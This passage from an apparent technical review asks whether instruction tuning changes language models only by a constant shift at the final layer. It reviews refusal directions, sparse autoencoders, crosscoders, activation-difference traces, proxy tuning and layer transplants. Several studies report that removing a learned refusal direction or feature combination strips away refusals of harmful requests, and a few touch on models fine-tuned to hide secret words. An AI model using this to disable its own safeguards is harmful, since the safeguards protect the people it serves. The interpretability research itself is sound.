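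| Llama-3.1-8B, dialogues only | 99% / 79% / 99% | 1% / 100% / 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fully tuned | 98% / 0% / 87% | 2% / 75% / 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, fully tuned | 85% / 4% / 13% | 3% / 68% / 27% |

In the fully tuned Llama and Gemma models, the base model's direction had little effect, while the tuned model's own direction controlled refusal almost completely. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction. The other two rows fit this conclusion less well. Removing the base direction from Qwen cut its refusals from 85% to 13%, although Du and colleagues count this transfer as unsuccessful. Adding the base direction to the dialogue-tuned Llama made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. They suggest that the dialogue-tuned version is easier to push towards refusing, and that preference training may have reduced this tendency in the fully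 tuned version.

Part of the difference in Llama may come from the prompts, because the base model received a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout while the tuned models received their chat templates. The best directions also came from different token positions, the fourth-last for the base model and the last for the fully tuned model. The Gemma comparison is cleaner because the templates were similar and both directions came from the last token at layer 23.

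The base direction may not represent refusal at all. Base Llama refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%, so the direction may mostly capture the topics of harmful requests. The comparison is still evidence against a constant shift, which would preserve the difference between the harmful and harmless averages whatever that difference represented. The directions came from layers between a third and a little over half of the way through each model. If the templates don't explain the difference in Gemma, tuning had changed the representations of harmful and harmless requests differently long before the final layer.

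### Confidence

Tuned models often differ from base models in confidence, and a general change in confidence is a natural candidate for a uniform change at the final layer. Entropy neurons, which are last-layer neurons that act mainly through normalisation, could produce it. To find these neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then picked the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary.

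Across five comparisons in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the base and tuned models shared eight to ten of these ten neurons. The shared neurons also had nearly the same output weights by the team's measure, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But the comparison covers only the weights. A neuron with unchanged output weights can still have a larger effect on confidence after tuning if changes in its input make it fire more strongly.

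### Changes that cosine similarity hides

Looking for one direction at a time only works for behaviours that a researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a broader search. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j(h)\,d_j$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most $z_j$ are zero for any given token.

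An SAE can reveal changes that barely affect the angle between two activations. Suppose tuning changes an activation from (100, 10, 0) to (100, 0, 10). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.99 because the first coordinate dominates both vectors. If the SAE's offset is (100, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The SAE then shows the change as one feature switching off and another switching on.

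Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found this kind of pattern in Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained four copies of the instruction-tuned model, each on one task, so the experiment measures the effect of further training on an assistant. The changes were measured with a frozen SAE of 262,144 features. The table gives the cosine similarity between the model before and after training, at an early and a late layer of the model's 26.

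| Training task | Layer 7: activations / SAE features | Layer 22: activations / SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The lower feature similarity doesn't by itself rule out a constant shift, since adding one vector everywhere could switch on the same features everywhere. In a more informative analysis of each task, Chopra subtracted the average change from the change at every token, which removes any constant shift, and then looked for the main directions in what remained. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variation. At layer 22, the largest direction accounted for only 17% to 33%, so the late changes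 varied from token to token in many directions. These percentages don't show how large the variation was compared with the average change.

Chopra also moved the original activations a short way along each main direction and recorded which features switched on or off. Some of these features had no obvious connection with the task. At layer 22, for example, the language model used to sort the feature descriptions classified four of the ten features recorded for the sentence task as concerning computer code.

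Chopra argues that training to refuse is unusual because it disrupts more features in early layers, with 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But this count includes ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so it represents three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity measure in the table, refusal training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as did training on the other tasks. Chopra also tested each copy on text from its own task, so differences between tasks may come from the text as well as the training.

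### Old features that respond to new prompts

Galichin and colleagues used SAEs to test whether tuning creates new features or makes existing ones fire in different places. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, then applied them to the tuned versions. The share of variation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the base models read chats instead of web text, and by only another 2% to 3% when the tuned models read the same chats.

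To check whether an SAE transfers well merely because tuning hardly changed the activations, the team selected tokens of web text on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% of tokens in the early and late layers and 17% in the middle layers. On these tokens, between a tenth and a half of the features active in either model were active in both. Since about 100 features fire per token in each model, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 active features. The original SAE still described the tuned activations reasonably well, but with a different selection of its features.

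Even a constant shift could change the set of active features differently for different prompts. Suppose a feature fires only above a value of 5, and the base model's values are 4 for the email request and 1 for the recipe. Adding 2 to both gives 6 and 3, so the feature now fires only on the email request. The softmax had the same effect on refusal probabilities. Feature counts are therefore weaker evidence of a selective change than a difference between raw average activations.

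The study then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15 of 26, the team ranked the base SAE's features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They did this separately for the base and tuned models. Only five features appeared in both lists of the top 64. From each list, they built the combination of features closest to the tuned model's refusal direction and tested it as an intervention:

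- Removing the combination from the tuned model's list cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the real refusal direction did. With the base model's list, the share fell only to about 70%.
- Adding the combination from the tuned model's list made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts. With the base model's list, it refused fewer than 5%.

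Some features already present in the base model respond to harmful requests only after tuning, and they help cause refusals. These features may not account for the whole change. The better combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real refusal direction, so it covered only about 26% of that direction's squared length. The rest could consist of other base-model features or something new. An SAE trained only on the base model can't identify a new feature, which would end up in its reconstruction error. The two lists also came from different tokens, since only the tuned model had a chat template.

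### Crosscoders and the features that only look new

A crosscoder avoids the limits of the base model's dictionary by learning from both models at once. It reads the two activations for the same token and reconstructs both, using shared values $f_j$ but separate vectors for each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

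If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to zero while $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$ doesn't, feature $j$ appears to exist only in the tuned model. The two offsets can account for a constant difference between the models, leaving the features to represent what varies with the input.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original training method makes many shared features look new. To keep few features active at a time, that method adds a penalty to the training loss:

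$$\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\right)$$

If a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, the penalty can push its base vector to zero. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept in two. When both vectors have length 1 and the feature fires at 1, a single shared feature adds 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add 1 each, so the total is the same and the penalty does not push training toward the shared version. The split version includes a feature that falsely appears to be unique to the tuned model.

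The team trained this kind of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the tuned model. They then measured how well each feature explained the base model's activations, including the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Most of the features were also present in the base model. A different training rule largely fixed this error. It has no penalty on vector length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch, so splitting a concept wastes one of a limited number of places.

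Many of the remaining features had narrow and recognisable triggers. Of two related to refusal, one fired strongly on "How to build a bomb?" and not at all on a hostile remark about French people, while the other did the reverse. Other features fired when the user stated something false, asked about the model's own feelings or specified the length of the answer. These features were at layer 13, only halfway through the model, which is hard to reconcile with the tuned model treating all behaviours alike until the final layer.

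Minder and colleagues also tested whether such features affect the output. They added the tuned model's features to the base model's activations at layer 13, then ran the result through the tuned model's upper layers. At the second to tenth tokens of the answer, adding the half of the features most specific to the tuned model halved the KL divergence from that model's normal output. Adding the less specific half reduced it by 6%.

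About 40% of the features specific to the tuned model fired mainly on the markers of the chat template. Replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's at those markers alone brought the output at least as close to the tuned model's as the more specific half of the features did. Since the base model never learned to use the template, some of these features may reflect the tuned model's familiarity with it and have little to do with any one behaviour. The method also can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that now fires on different inputs, so it doesn't settle the question that Galichin and colleagues raised.

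A more direct option is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\Delta_\ell(x) \approx b + \sum_j z_j(x)\,d_j$$

This separates a change shared by all inputs, described by $b$, from changes that depend on the input, described by the sum. If tuning added only a constant vector, $b$ would be enough to describe it without any features. According to Galichin and colleagues, Aranguri and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind in 2025 and isolated features responsible for particular changes in behaviour, including refusal.

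### A constant trace of narrow fine-tuning

The best evidence that fine-tuning can add a constant component comes from models trained on a narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues develop the method behind the forum post on false baking facts, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. It works as follows:

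1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all texts, separately for each position.
3. Turn each average into words. One way is the logit lens. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt in which the model repeats tokens, so that it outputs a word for whatever the vector represents.
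4. Add a scaled copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday prompts, and compare the answers with the fine-tuning data.

The team applied this to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, some on bad medical or financial advice, and others to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. When the team added the average difference to the cat model and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cat-themed coffee.

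To measure how much information the averages contain, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the averages did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances.

A further test shows that the fine-tuned models use this component. At every token, the team replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in two of the three, and the small deterioration in the third was no larger than with control vectors. The paper attributes the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a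 model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, and it keeps doing so on unrelated text.

More varied training data weakens the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it considerably. With twice as many ordinary texts as fine-tuning documents, the answers in step 4 were nearly as unrelated to the fine-tuning data as normal answers, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. Mixing in ordinary text also made the models learn the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents similarly reduced how well they learned those facts.

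The data used for broad instruction tuning is far more varied than any of these datasets, and the study found little or no readable trace after chat tuning. Models tuned for a fairly broad subject area fell in between. In five comparisons for each of two model families, the traces of narrow fine-tuning remained readable even when the researchers subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's, so the difference also included all of the instruction tuning.

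Instruction tuning could add a constant vector without leaving a readable trace, because a general tendency to behave like an assistant may not correspond to any particular words. The test also used web text, which contains no chat markers. A feature that fires in the same way at the end of every chat template would add the same vector to the email request and the recipe but nothing to a news article, so an average over web text would miss it.

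### How a constant shift and selective changes can coexist

Any change can be split into an average part and a part that varies with the prompt:

$$\Delta_\ell(x) = v + s(x)$$

For example, $v$ might have a length of 10 and be at right angles to the refusal direction. The selective part $s(x)$ might have a length of 3 along the refusal direction for harmful requests and be zero for all others. The whole change would then have a length of about 10.4 for the email request and 10 for the recipe. The two lengths are almost equal, and $v$ would account for 92% of the squared length even for the email request, although only $s(x)$ would move the model towards refusing.

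Because $v$ cancels out, the refusal directions of the two models, $r_{\text{tuned}}$ and $r_{\text{base}}$, differ only by the selective part:

$$r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{base}} = \overline{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{s}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the example, the refusal direction changes by 3 units. The truthfulness direction stays the same because $s(x)$ is zero for both true and false statements. Du and colleagues found this combination in Llama, subject to the reservation about templates. The same layers could also have had a constant shift, which would not have affected either result.

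Except for those of the entropy neurons, these measurements come from layers before the final one, mostly near the middle of the stack, so they are stronger evidence against the claim about timing than against uniformity at the final layer. The selective differences at layer 13 or 23 could in principle shrink before the output, but the interventions on refusal show that at least some of them affect the answer.

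## Experiments that change only the output distribution

A researcher can also leave the base model's layers unchanged, adjust only its next-token scores (logits), and check whether its answers then resemble the tuned model's. If tuning added a fixed vector at the final layer, then, ignoring normalisation, adding a fixed vector to the base model's logits should reproduce the tuned model's behaviour.

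The test means little unless the change to the logits is restricted in some way. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) notes an identity that holds for any pair of models:

$$z_{\text{tuned}} = z_{\text{base}} + (z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

Every effect of tuning is therefore a change to the logits, no matter how deep in the network it arises. The hypothesis is that the term in brackets is the same for every prompt.

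### Where the two models choose different tokens

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason to expect a simple change. Lin and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 prompts with tuned models, always picking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens also ranked first in the base model, and 92.2% ranked in its top three. Most of the others were words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on.

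These percentages understate the change. Base models readily continue a refusal once it has begun, so most of the refusal's tokens count as unchanged even if the base model would never have started it.

Even if only a few tokens change, the rule for changing them may be complicated. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program may play the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

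*Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes a way to test whether the few changed tokens matter, using models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The experimenter inserts tokens sampled from the trained model at selected positions while the base model writes, then does the reverse. Such a swap can show which tokens account for an improvement, but not that the change behind them is simple, since the trained model uses all its layers to produce each inserted token.

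### Offsets from a smaller pair of models

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, change the output of a large base model without touching its weights. They run a small base model and its tuned version alongside it, and add the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's:

$$z_t = z_t^{\text{large base}} + \big(z_t^{\text{small tuned}} - z_t^{\text{small base}}\big)$$

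With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair as the small models, proxy tuning closed an average of 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-13B, and 88.1% for the 70B model. Results varied by task. For the 70B model, the share of toxic answers fell from 67.4% to zero, matching the chat version. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, well short of the chat version's 51.8%. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, proxy tuning did better than the chat version when the models wrote their own answers (85.1% of answers were true and informative, against 79.6%), but worse on multiple-choice questions (59.2% correct, against 68.3%).

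The small models compute a new offset at every token of the answer, based on the prompt and the answer so far, so the offset is not a uniform change. The small chat model can raise the score of "I" on the email request and leave it unchanged on the cake recipe. The method therefore moves the computation that determines which scores change into the two small models, each of which has a full stack of layers.

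The team also measured how much proxy tuning raised the probability of the tokens it chose in mathematical solutions. The average rise was 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where it gives the result. This difference alone would not rule out a constant shift, because the softmax can turn equal changes in logits into unequal changes in probability.

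*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* later extended the method to models with different vocabularies. Two 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models steered Llama-3.1-8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. So the offset is useful even to a model from another family, but it still depends on the text.

### Three hand-written rules

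Hewitt and colleagues replaced the small models with rules simple enough to write by hand. The rules give each token $w$ a score $r(w,x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, and the program adds this score to the base model's logit:

$$z'_w(x) = z_w(x) + r(w,x)$$

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, comparing it with the same model after instruction tuning on about 1,000 examples. A language model judged which answer was better, with a correction for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with all three. The last column shows its win rate when they removed one rule and kept the other two.

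| Rule | Change to the logits | Same in every context? | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the answer | Adds a score to the end-of-text token that grows steadily, reaching 6 after 100 tokens | No, it depends on length | 10.4% |
| Change 15 fixed tokens | Lowers eight tokens by 3 to 6 and raises seven by 1 | Yes | 16.3% |
| Avoid repetition | Lowers every token already used by 1.5 | No, it depends on earlier text | 14.3% |

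Of the three rules, only the one for 15 fixed tokens is a constant shift. It makes "I", "We", "What", "should" and some characters from the chat format less likely, and it makes the exclamation mark and symbols used for lists and headings more likely. Removing this rule did less damage than removing either of the others, and the remaining two still gave a win rate of 16.3%. The team doesn't report a result for this rule alone.

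In the printed code, the repetition rule starts counting at the user's turn, so it penalises words from the instruction as well as tokens the model has already used in its response. For the recipe request, "lemon" and "cake" would have lower scores from the first token of the answer. The paper's description of the rule mentions only tokens from the response.

The experiment supports the idea that a base model already connects instructions with suitable answers. In a separate test, Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gave a higher probability to the right answer for an instruction than to a good answer for a different instruction. The base Llama did so in 80.4% of cases and the tuned Llama in 77.4%. But the rules recover only part of what tuning adds. The team printed three sample answers, chosen without regard to quality, and considered only one really good.

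Refusal is harder for these rules to handle. The team lowered "I", "We" and "should" because the base model used them to refuse reasonable requests. The rule is the same for every request, so it also lowers "I" by 5 for the email request, which makes a refusal beginning "I can't" much less likely.

### When one fixed vector is enough

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) studies the constant shift by itself. The method keeps the model frozen and adds the same vector $\delta$, with one entry per vocabulary token, to the logits at every step. The paper also derives the condition under which this can match the best possible result.

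The derivation starts from a common training goal, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the base model in KL divergence. The ideal correction to the logit of a token $y$ is $\log Z(x, y_{<t}, y)$. It is large when the answers that the base model would go on to write after that token earn high rewards. A fixed vector can reproduce this correction exactly only if

$$\log Z(x, y_{<t}, y) = \delta(y) + c_t(x, y_{<t})$$

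for every prompt $x$ and every partial answer $y_{<t}$ that the model can reach. The term $c_t$ may vary with the context because it adds the same amount to all tokens, which the softmax ignores. The differences between tokens have to be the same everywhere.

Selective refusal violates this condition. Suppose the ideal correction favours "I" over "Sure" by 6 on the email request and "Sure" over "I" by 6 on the recipe. No fixed vector can do both, and the average of the two corrections is zero. A smaller shift might still produce refusals on the right prompts if the base model already distinguishes them, but it would not match the ideal correction.

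A fixed vector also keeps acting after it is no longer useful. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mainly made the word "Step" more likely at the start of a solution. When the model always picked its most likely token, beginning the answer with "Step" worked better than adding the vector. They think the vector did worse because it keeps disturbing the choice of later tokens.

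### A new unembedding matrix

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allow a more flexible change. They keep all of the base model's layers and train an addition $\Delta W$ to its unembedding matrix:

$$z'(x) = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\,h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the final vector after normalisation. They give the same text to the modified model and the tuned one, and adjust $\Delta W$ to minimise the KL divergence from the tuned model's next-token distribution to the modified model's. They call whatever the matrix can learn this way superficial knowledge, because the matrix can't change how the layers combine information from different tokens.

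The table compares the base model, the tuned model, and the base model with the new matrix. The harm column covers 100 harmful questions and gives the share of answers that a GPT model assigned the highest harm rating. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | Harm: base / tuned / new matrix | GSM8K mathematics: base / tuned / new matrix | TruthfulQA: base / tuned / new matrix |
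|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66% / 0% / 0% | 3.7% / 23.0% / 14.0% | 34% / 68% / 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80% / 0% / 0% | 6.6% / 32.4% / 22.6% | 23% / 71% / 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% / 6% / 12% | 22.4% / 44.0% / 27.7% | 33% / 75% / 64% |
| Qwen-3B | 29% / 0% / 0% | 63.8% / 72.3% / 67.0% | 40% / 74% / 65% |

The new matrix produced nearly all of the improvement in safety. It also removed all the toxic answers on another benchmark, for every model. Chen and colleagues report that it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness for the two Llama models. It recovered only about 25% of the mathematics gain in Mistral and 38% in Qwen.

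One of their examples shows the kind of mistake that remains. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model with the new matrix set out the solution step by step, as the tuned model did, and worked out the three costs correctly. But it then added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894, while the tuned model gave the correct total of \$694. Within answers, the new matrix brought the KL divergence from the tuned model close to zero for roughly the first ten tokens, but matched later tokens less well.

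The matrix is fixed, but its effect on the logits varies with the prompt, as with any change to the unembedding. For Llama-2-7B, the matrix has about 131 million entries, while a fixed vector of logit changes would have 32,000. The result therefore does not show whether a fixed vector would have been enough for safety.

It does show that the base model's final vector already contains what is needed to respond differently to the harmful questions in this test. It is less clear how finely the matrix separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The safety benchmark contains only harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The TruthfulQA results make blanket refusal unlikely, because uninformative answers count as failures there. But Chen and colleagues fitted and tested the matrix on questions from the same four benchmarks, none of which was designed to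 measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The matrix could have learned to tell one benchmark's questions from another's without learning to tell a request to break into a neighbour's email from a request to recover one's own.

A second version of the method uses even less information. It predicts the change in the logits from the base model's own highest logits, setting the rest to zero:

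$$z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{base}} \approx W_{\text{trans}}\,\mathrm{topk}(z_{\text{base}})$$

The team fitted this matrix on Llama-2-7B and attached it to Llama-2-13B, where it cut the share of maximally harmful answers from 80% to zero. They also used it to repair a chat model that further fine-tuning had made unsafe. There it cut the share of such answers from 96% to 8%, while accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, dropped by only one percentage point. The base model's leading candidates for the next token thus contain enough information to trigger a refusal on these questions, and the correction again depends on what those candidates are.

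### Picking a random number

A change in temperature would be an even simpler uniform change than a fixed vector. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T$ below 1 makes the model more confident on every prompt. Tuned models are often more confident than their base models, so tuning might have a similar effect.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) tested confidence where there is no right answer by asking models for a random whole number. Ansari calculated the probability of every number in the range instead of drawing samples. The study compared 15 base models of up to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions. For numbers from 1 to 30, it measured the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance ranges from 0, when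 all numbers are equally likely, to about 0.967, when the model always gives the same one.

Tuning increased the distance in all 15 pairs, by between 0.115 and 0.831. A lower temperature would also increase it, but would not change the order of the candidates. Suppose each number were a single token and a base model gave 17 a probability of 0.178 and 15 a probability of 0.10. At a temperature of 0.1, 17 would be about 320 times as likely as 15, and at still lower temperatures 17 would have almost all the probability.

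Qwen3-1.7B did the opposite. Its base version favoured 17, with a probability of 0.178. The tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 only 0.0004.

Temperature can change which number a model gives most often when the candidates start with different digits, because a number can consist of several tokens and temperature acts on each one. Suppose a model starts with "1" 40% of the time and follows it with "7" half the time, so 17 has a probability of 0.20. It starts with "2" the other 60% of the time and spreads the second digit evenly over ten options, so each of those numbers has a probability of 0.06. At a very low temperature, the model almost always starts with "2", so it almost never gives 17, although 17 was originally its most likely answer.

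Qwen's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, and 15 and 17 both start with "1", so they differ only at the second digit. Changing the temperature can't put "5" ahead of "7" there if the base model gave "7" a higher probability. The only other factor is how likely the model is to stop after each number, and that likelihood would have to differ a great deal between 15 and 17 to reverse their order.

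The two versions also received different prompts. The base models continued a pattern of two worked examples, while the tuned models used their chat templates, with "Answer: " already filled in. This difference could explain some of the reversal, especially where the base model had almost no preference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the favourite changed from 25 to 14, but the base model had given 25 a probability of only 0.045, compared with 0.033 under an even spread. The base Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 more than five times its even share, so its reversal is harder to attribute to the prompt.

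A constant logit offset could produce the reversal, since it can raise one token's logit and lower another's. For a single prompt and a single token, some offset can turn any distribution into any other, as long as every probability is above zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, the log-odds of 15 against 17 rose from below zero before tuning to about 7.8 afterwards, so the offset would have to favour "5" over "7" by more than 7.8.

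However, the same offset would apply to every prompt. After "3 + 4 =", it would replace "7" with "5" unless the base model gave "7" at least 2,400 times the probability of "5". The model might still answer sums this easy correctly, but it would write "5" instead of "7" in many places where the base model favored "7" less strongly. A reversal on one prompt is therefore compatible with a constant offset, which can be tested by applying the same offset to other prompts.

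Ansari also found that tuned models almost never choose the first or last number of a range. When the range is 1 to 5, the typical tuned model gives 5 a probability 0.0007 times that of the average number between the ends. When the range is 1 to 10, it gives 5 about a quarter of its even share. The corresponding figures for base models were 0.6 and 1.41. A single penalty on the token "5" would not easily explain why the drop is far larger when 5 is the end of the range. However, these figures are medians over many models, and the competing numbers differ between the two ranges.

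A stricter check would compare the same model across ranges. If tuning adds a constant offset, it should change the log-odds of 15 against 17 by the same amount whether the range ends at 20, 30 or 100. Ansari has released the full distributions, so researchers can calculate this without rerunning the models.

### Sufficient changes and actual changes

When a simple change to the output makes a base model behave like a tuned one, the change is sufficient for that behaviour. Training may still have produced the behaviour in another way. Llama-2-13B provides a clear example, because several quite different methods bring its toxic answers down to zero or almost zero:

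- Lin and colleagues' prompting method, which places the same instructions and a few example answers before every request, and leaves all the weights as they are. Chen and colleagues ran this test.
- Chen and colleagues' new unembedding matrix, which leaves the layers as they are.
- Proxy tuning, which takes its offsets from two smaller models.
- The instruction tuning that produced the chat version.

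The fixed prompt works through attention in every layer, while the new matrix acts only after the last one. They can't both describe what instruction tuning did to the weights, and the toxicity scores are no reason to prefer either. The fitting method for the new matrix makes this problem worse, because it favors any change that imitates the tuned model's output, regardless of how the tuned model produces it.

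A model's weights can provide evidence that tuning did not make a particular change, even if that change would be enough to produce the tuned model's behavior. Miyashita found that tuning barely altered the 30 strongest directions of the unembedding in Gemma-2-2B. A new unembedding matrix might be able to make the base model refuse harmful requests, but the developers' tuning probably didn't work that way.

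Failures are more informative, because if the best constant vector can't reproduce the tuned model's answers, then tuning was not a constant shift at the output. The same reasoning applies to the new matrix in Mistral, which scored 27.7% in mathematics, compared with 44.0% for the tuned model. This suggests that tuning also changed the final vectors, not just how the model turns them into scores. But Chen and colleagues may not have found the best matrix. They had about 3,000 questions in total to fit more than 130 million numbers, so a larger training set might narrow the gap.

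## Experiments that swap layers between the two models

The output experiments show which changes would be enough to make a base model behave like a tuned one. Researchers can find out which changes a tuned model relies on by building hybrids that take some layers from one version and the rest from the other. If tuning had changed only the final layer, a base model given the tuned final layer would behave like the tuned model, and swapping any earlier layers would make no difference.

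### Why parts of the two models fit together

Ordinary patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, as Du and colleagues did with true and false statements. Cross-model patching copies an activation from one model into another on the same prompt, a distinction that *Weight Patching* (2026) also draws. Prakash and colleagues introduced the cross-model method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), where they studied only how models keep track of the things a text mentions. The components that did this in the base model also did so in three fine-tuned versions, with help from some extra components.

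Researchers can exchange either activations or weights. Copying the tuned model's residual stream after layer 19 into the base model at every token position has the same result as joining the tuned model's first 19 layers to the base model's remaining layers, which Laubrock calls model stitching. Copying the stream at only some positions shows where in the prompt the difference lies. Exchanging only the feed-forward networks leaves each model's attention in place.

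Layers can be swapped between the two models because the tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so its residual stream keeps largely the same coordinates. If the two networks had been trained separately from scratch, the 700th entry of the residual stream would have unrelated meanings in each, and the upper layers of one could not use the other's state without a trained adapter in between.

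Laubrock checked this assumption before stitching base and fine-tuned checkpoints together. One check was CKA, which isn't sufficient alone because it ignores rotations. Another measured how well each hybrid predicted 40 ordinary texts, since predictions should get worse if the upper layers can't use the state they receive. In the most extreme hybrids, one checkpoint supplied all the layers, and the other supplied only the initial token vectors or only the final normalisation and unembedding. In 15 of 16 such cases, the hybrid's judgements were almost exactly as accurate as those of the checkpoint that supplied the layers. So tuning's changes to the steps after the final layer had almost no effect on the accuracy of these judgements.

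Patching also requires the same token at each position in both models, which rules out giving a chat template to the tuned model alone.

### The convergence gap

*The Convergence Gap* measures how late in the stack a model settles on its next token. Zhou decodes a distribution from each layer, with the logit lens or the tuned lens, and compares it with the same model's final distribution:

$$G_\ell(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\ell(x)\,\|\,q_L(x)\big)$$

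$G_\ell$ compares two distributions from the same model, so it is not the KL divergence between the base and tuned models. Suppose that after layer 25 both models give "I" and "Sure" 50% each. The base model's final probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the tuned model's are 90% and 10%. The gap at layer 25 is then 0.02 nats in the base model and 0.51 nats in the tuned one, although both models make the same predictions at that layer.

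In the example, the whole difference comes from the tuned model's greater final confidence. Zhou therefore matched token positions by final confidence, by entropy (how widely the probability is spread) and by the lead of the top token over the next. The late-layer differences between tuned and base models (0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens) come from these matched positions in six model pairs, so greater final confidence is unlikely to explain why the tuned models settle later. Two measures that don't use the final distribution support this conclusion. The tuned models' predictions changed more from one layer to the next, and their top candidate changed an average of 0.203 more times in the remaining layers.

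If tuning added a constant vector at the final layer, we would expect a larger gap, because the final distribution would move away from the earlier ones, which would stay the same. Matching for confidence wouldn't remove this effect, because the model could be equally confident about a different token. We therefore can't use the gap to distinguish a self-contained late change from one that builds up through the network.

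### Moving feed-forward networks between models

Zhou next transplanted feed-forward networks between the models, in overlapping windows that each covered about 40% of the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the windows were layers 0–12, 9–21 and 19–31. Both models received the same text. The table gives the change in the convergence gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats, averaged over five model pairs.

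| Transplant | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned networks into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
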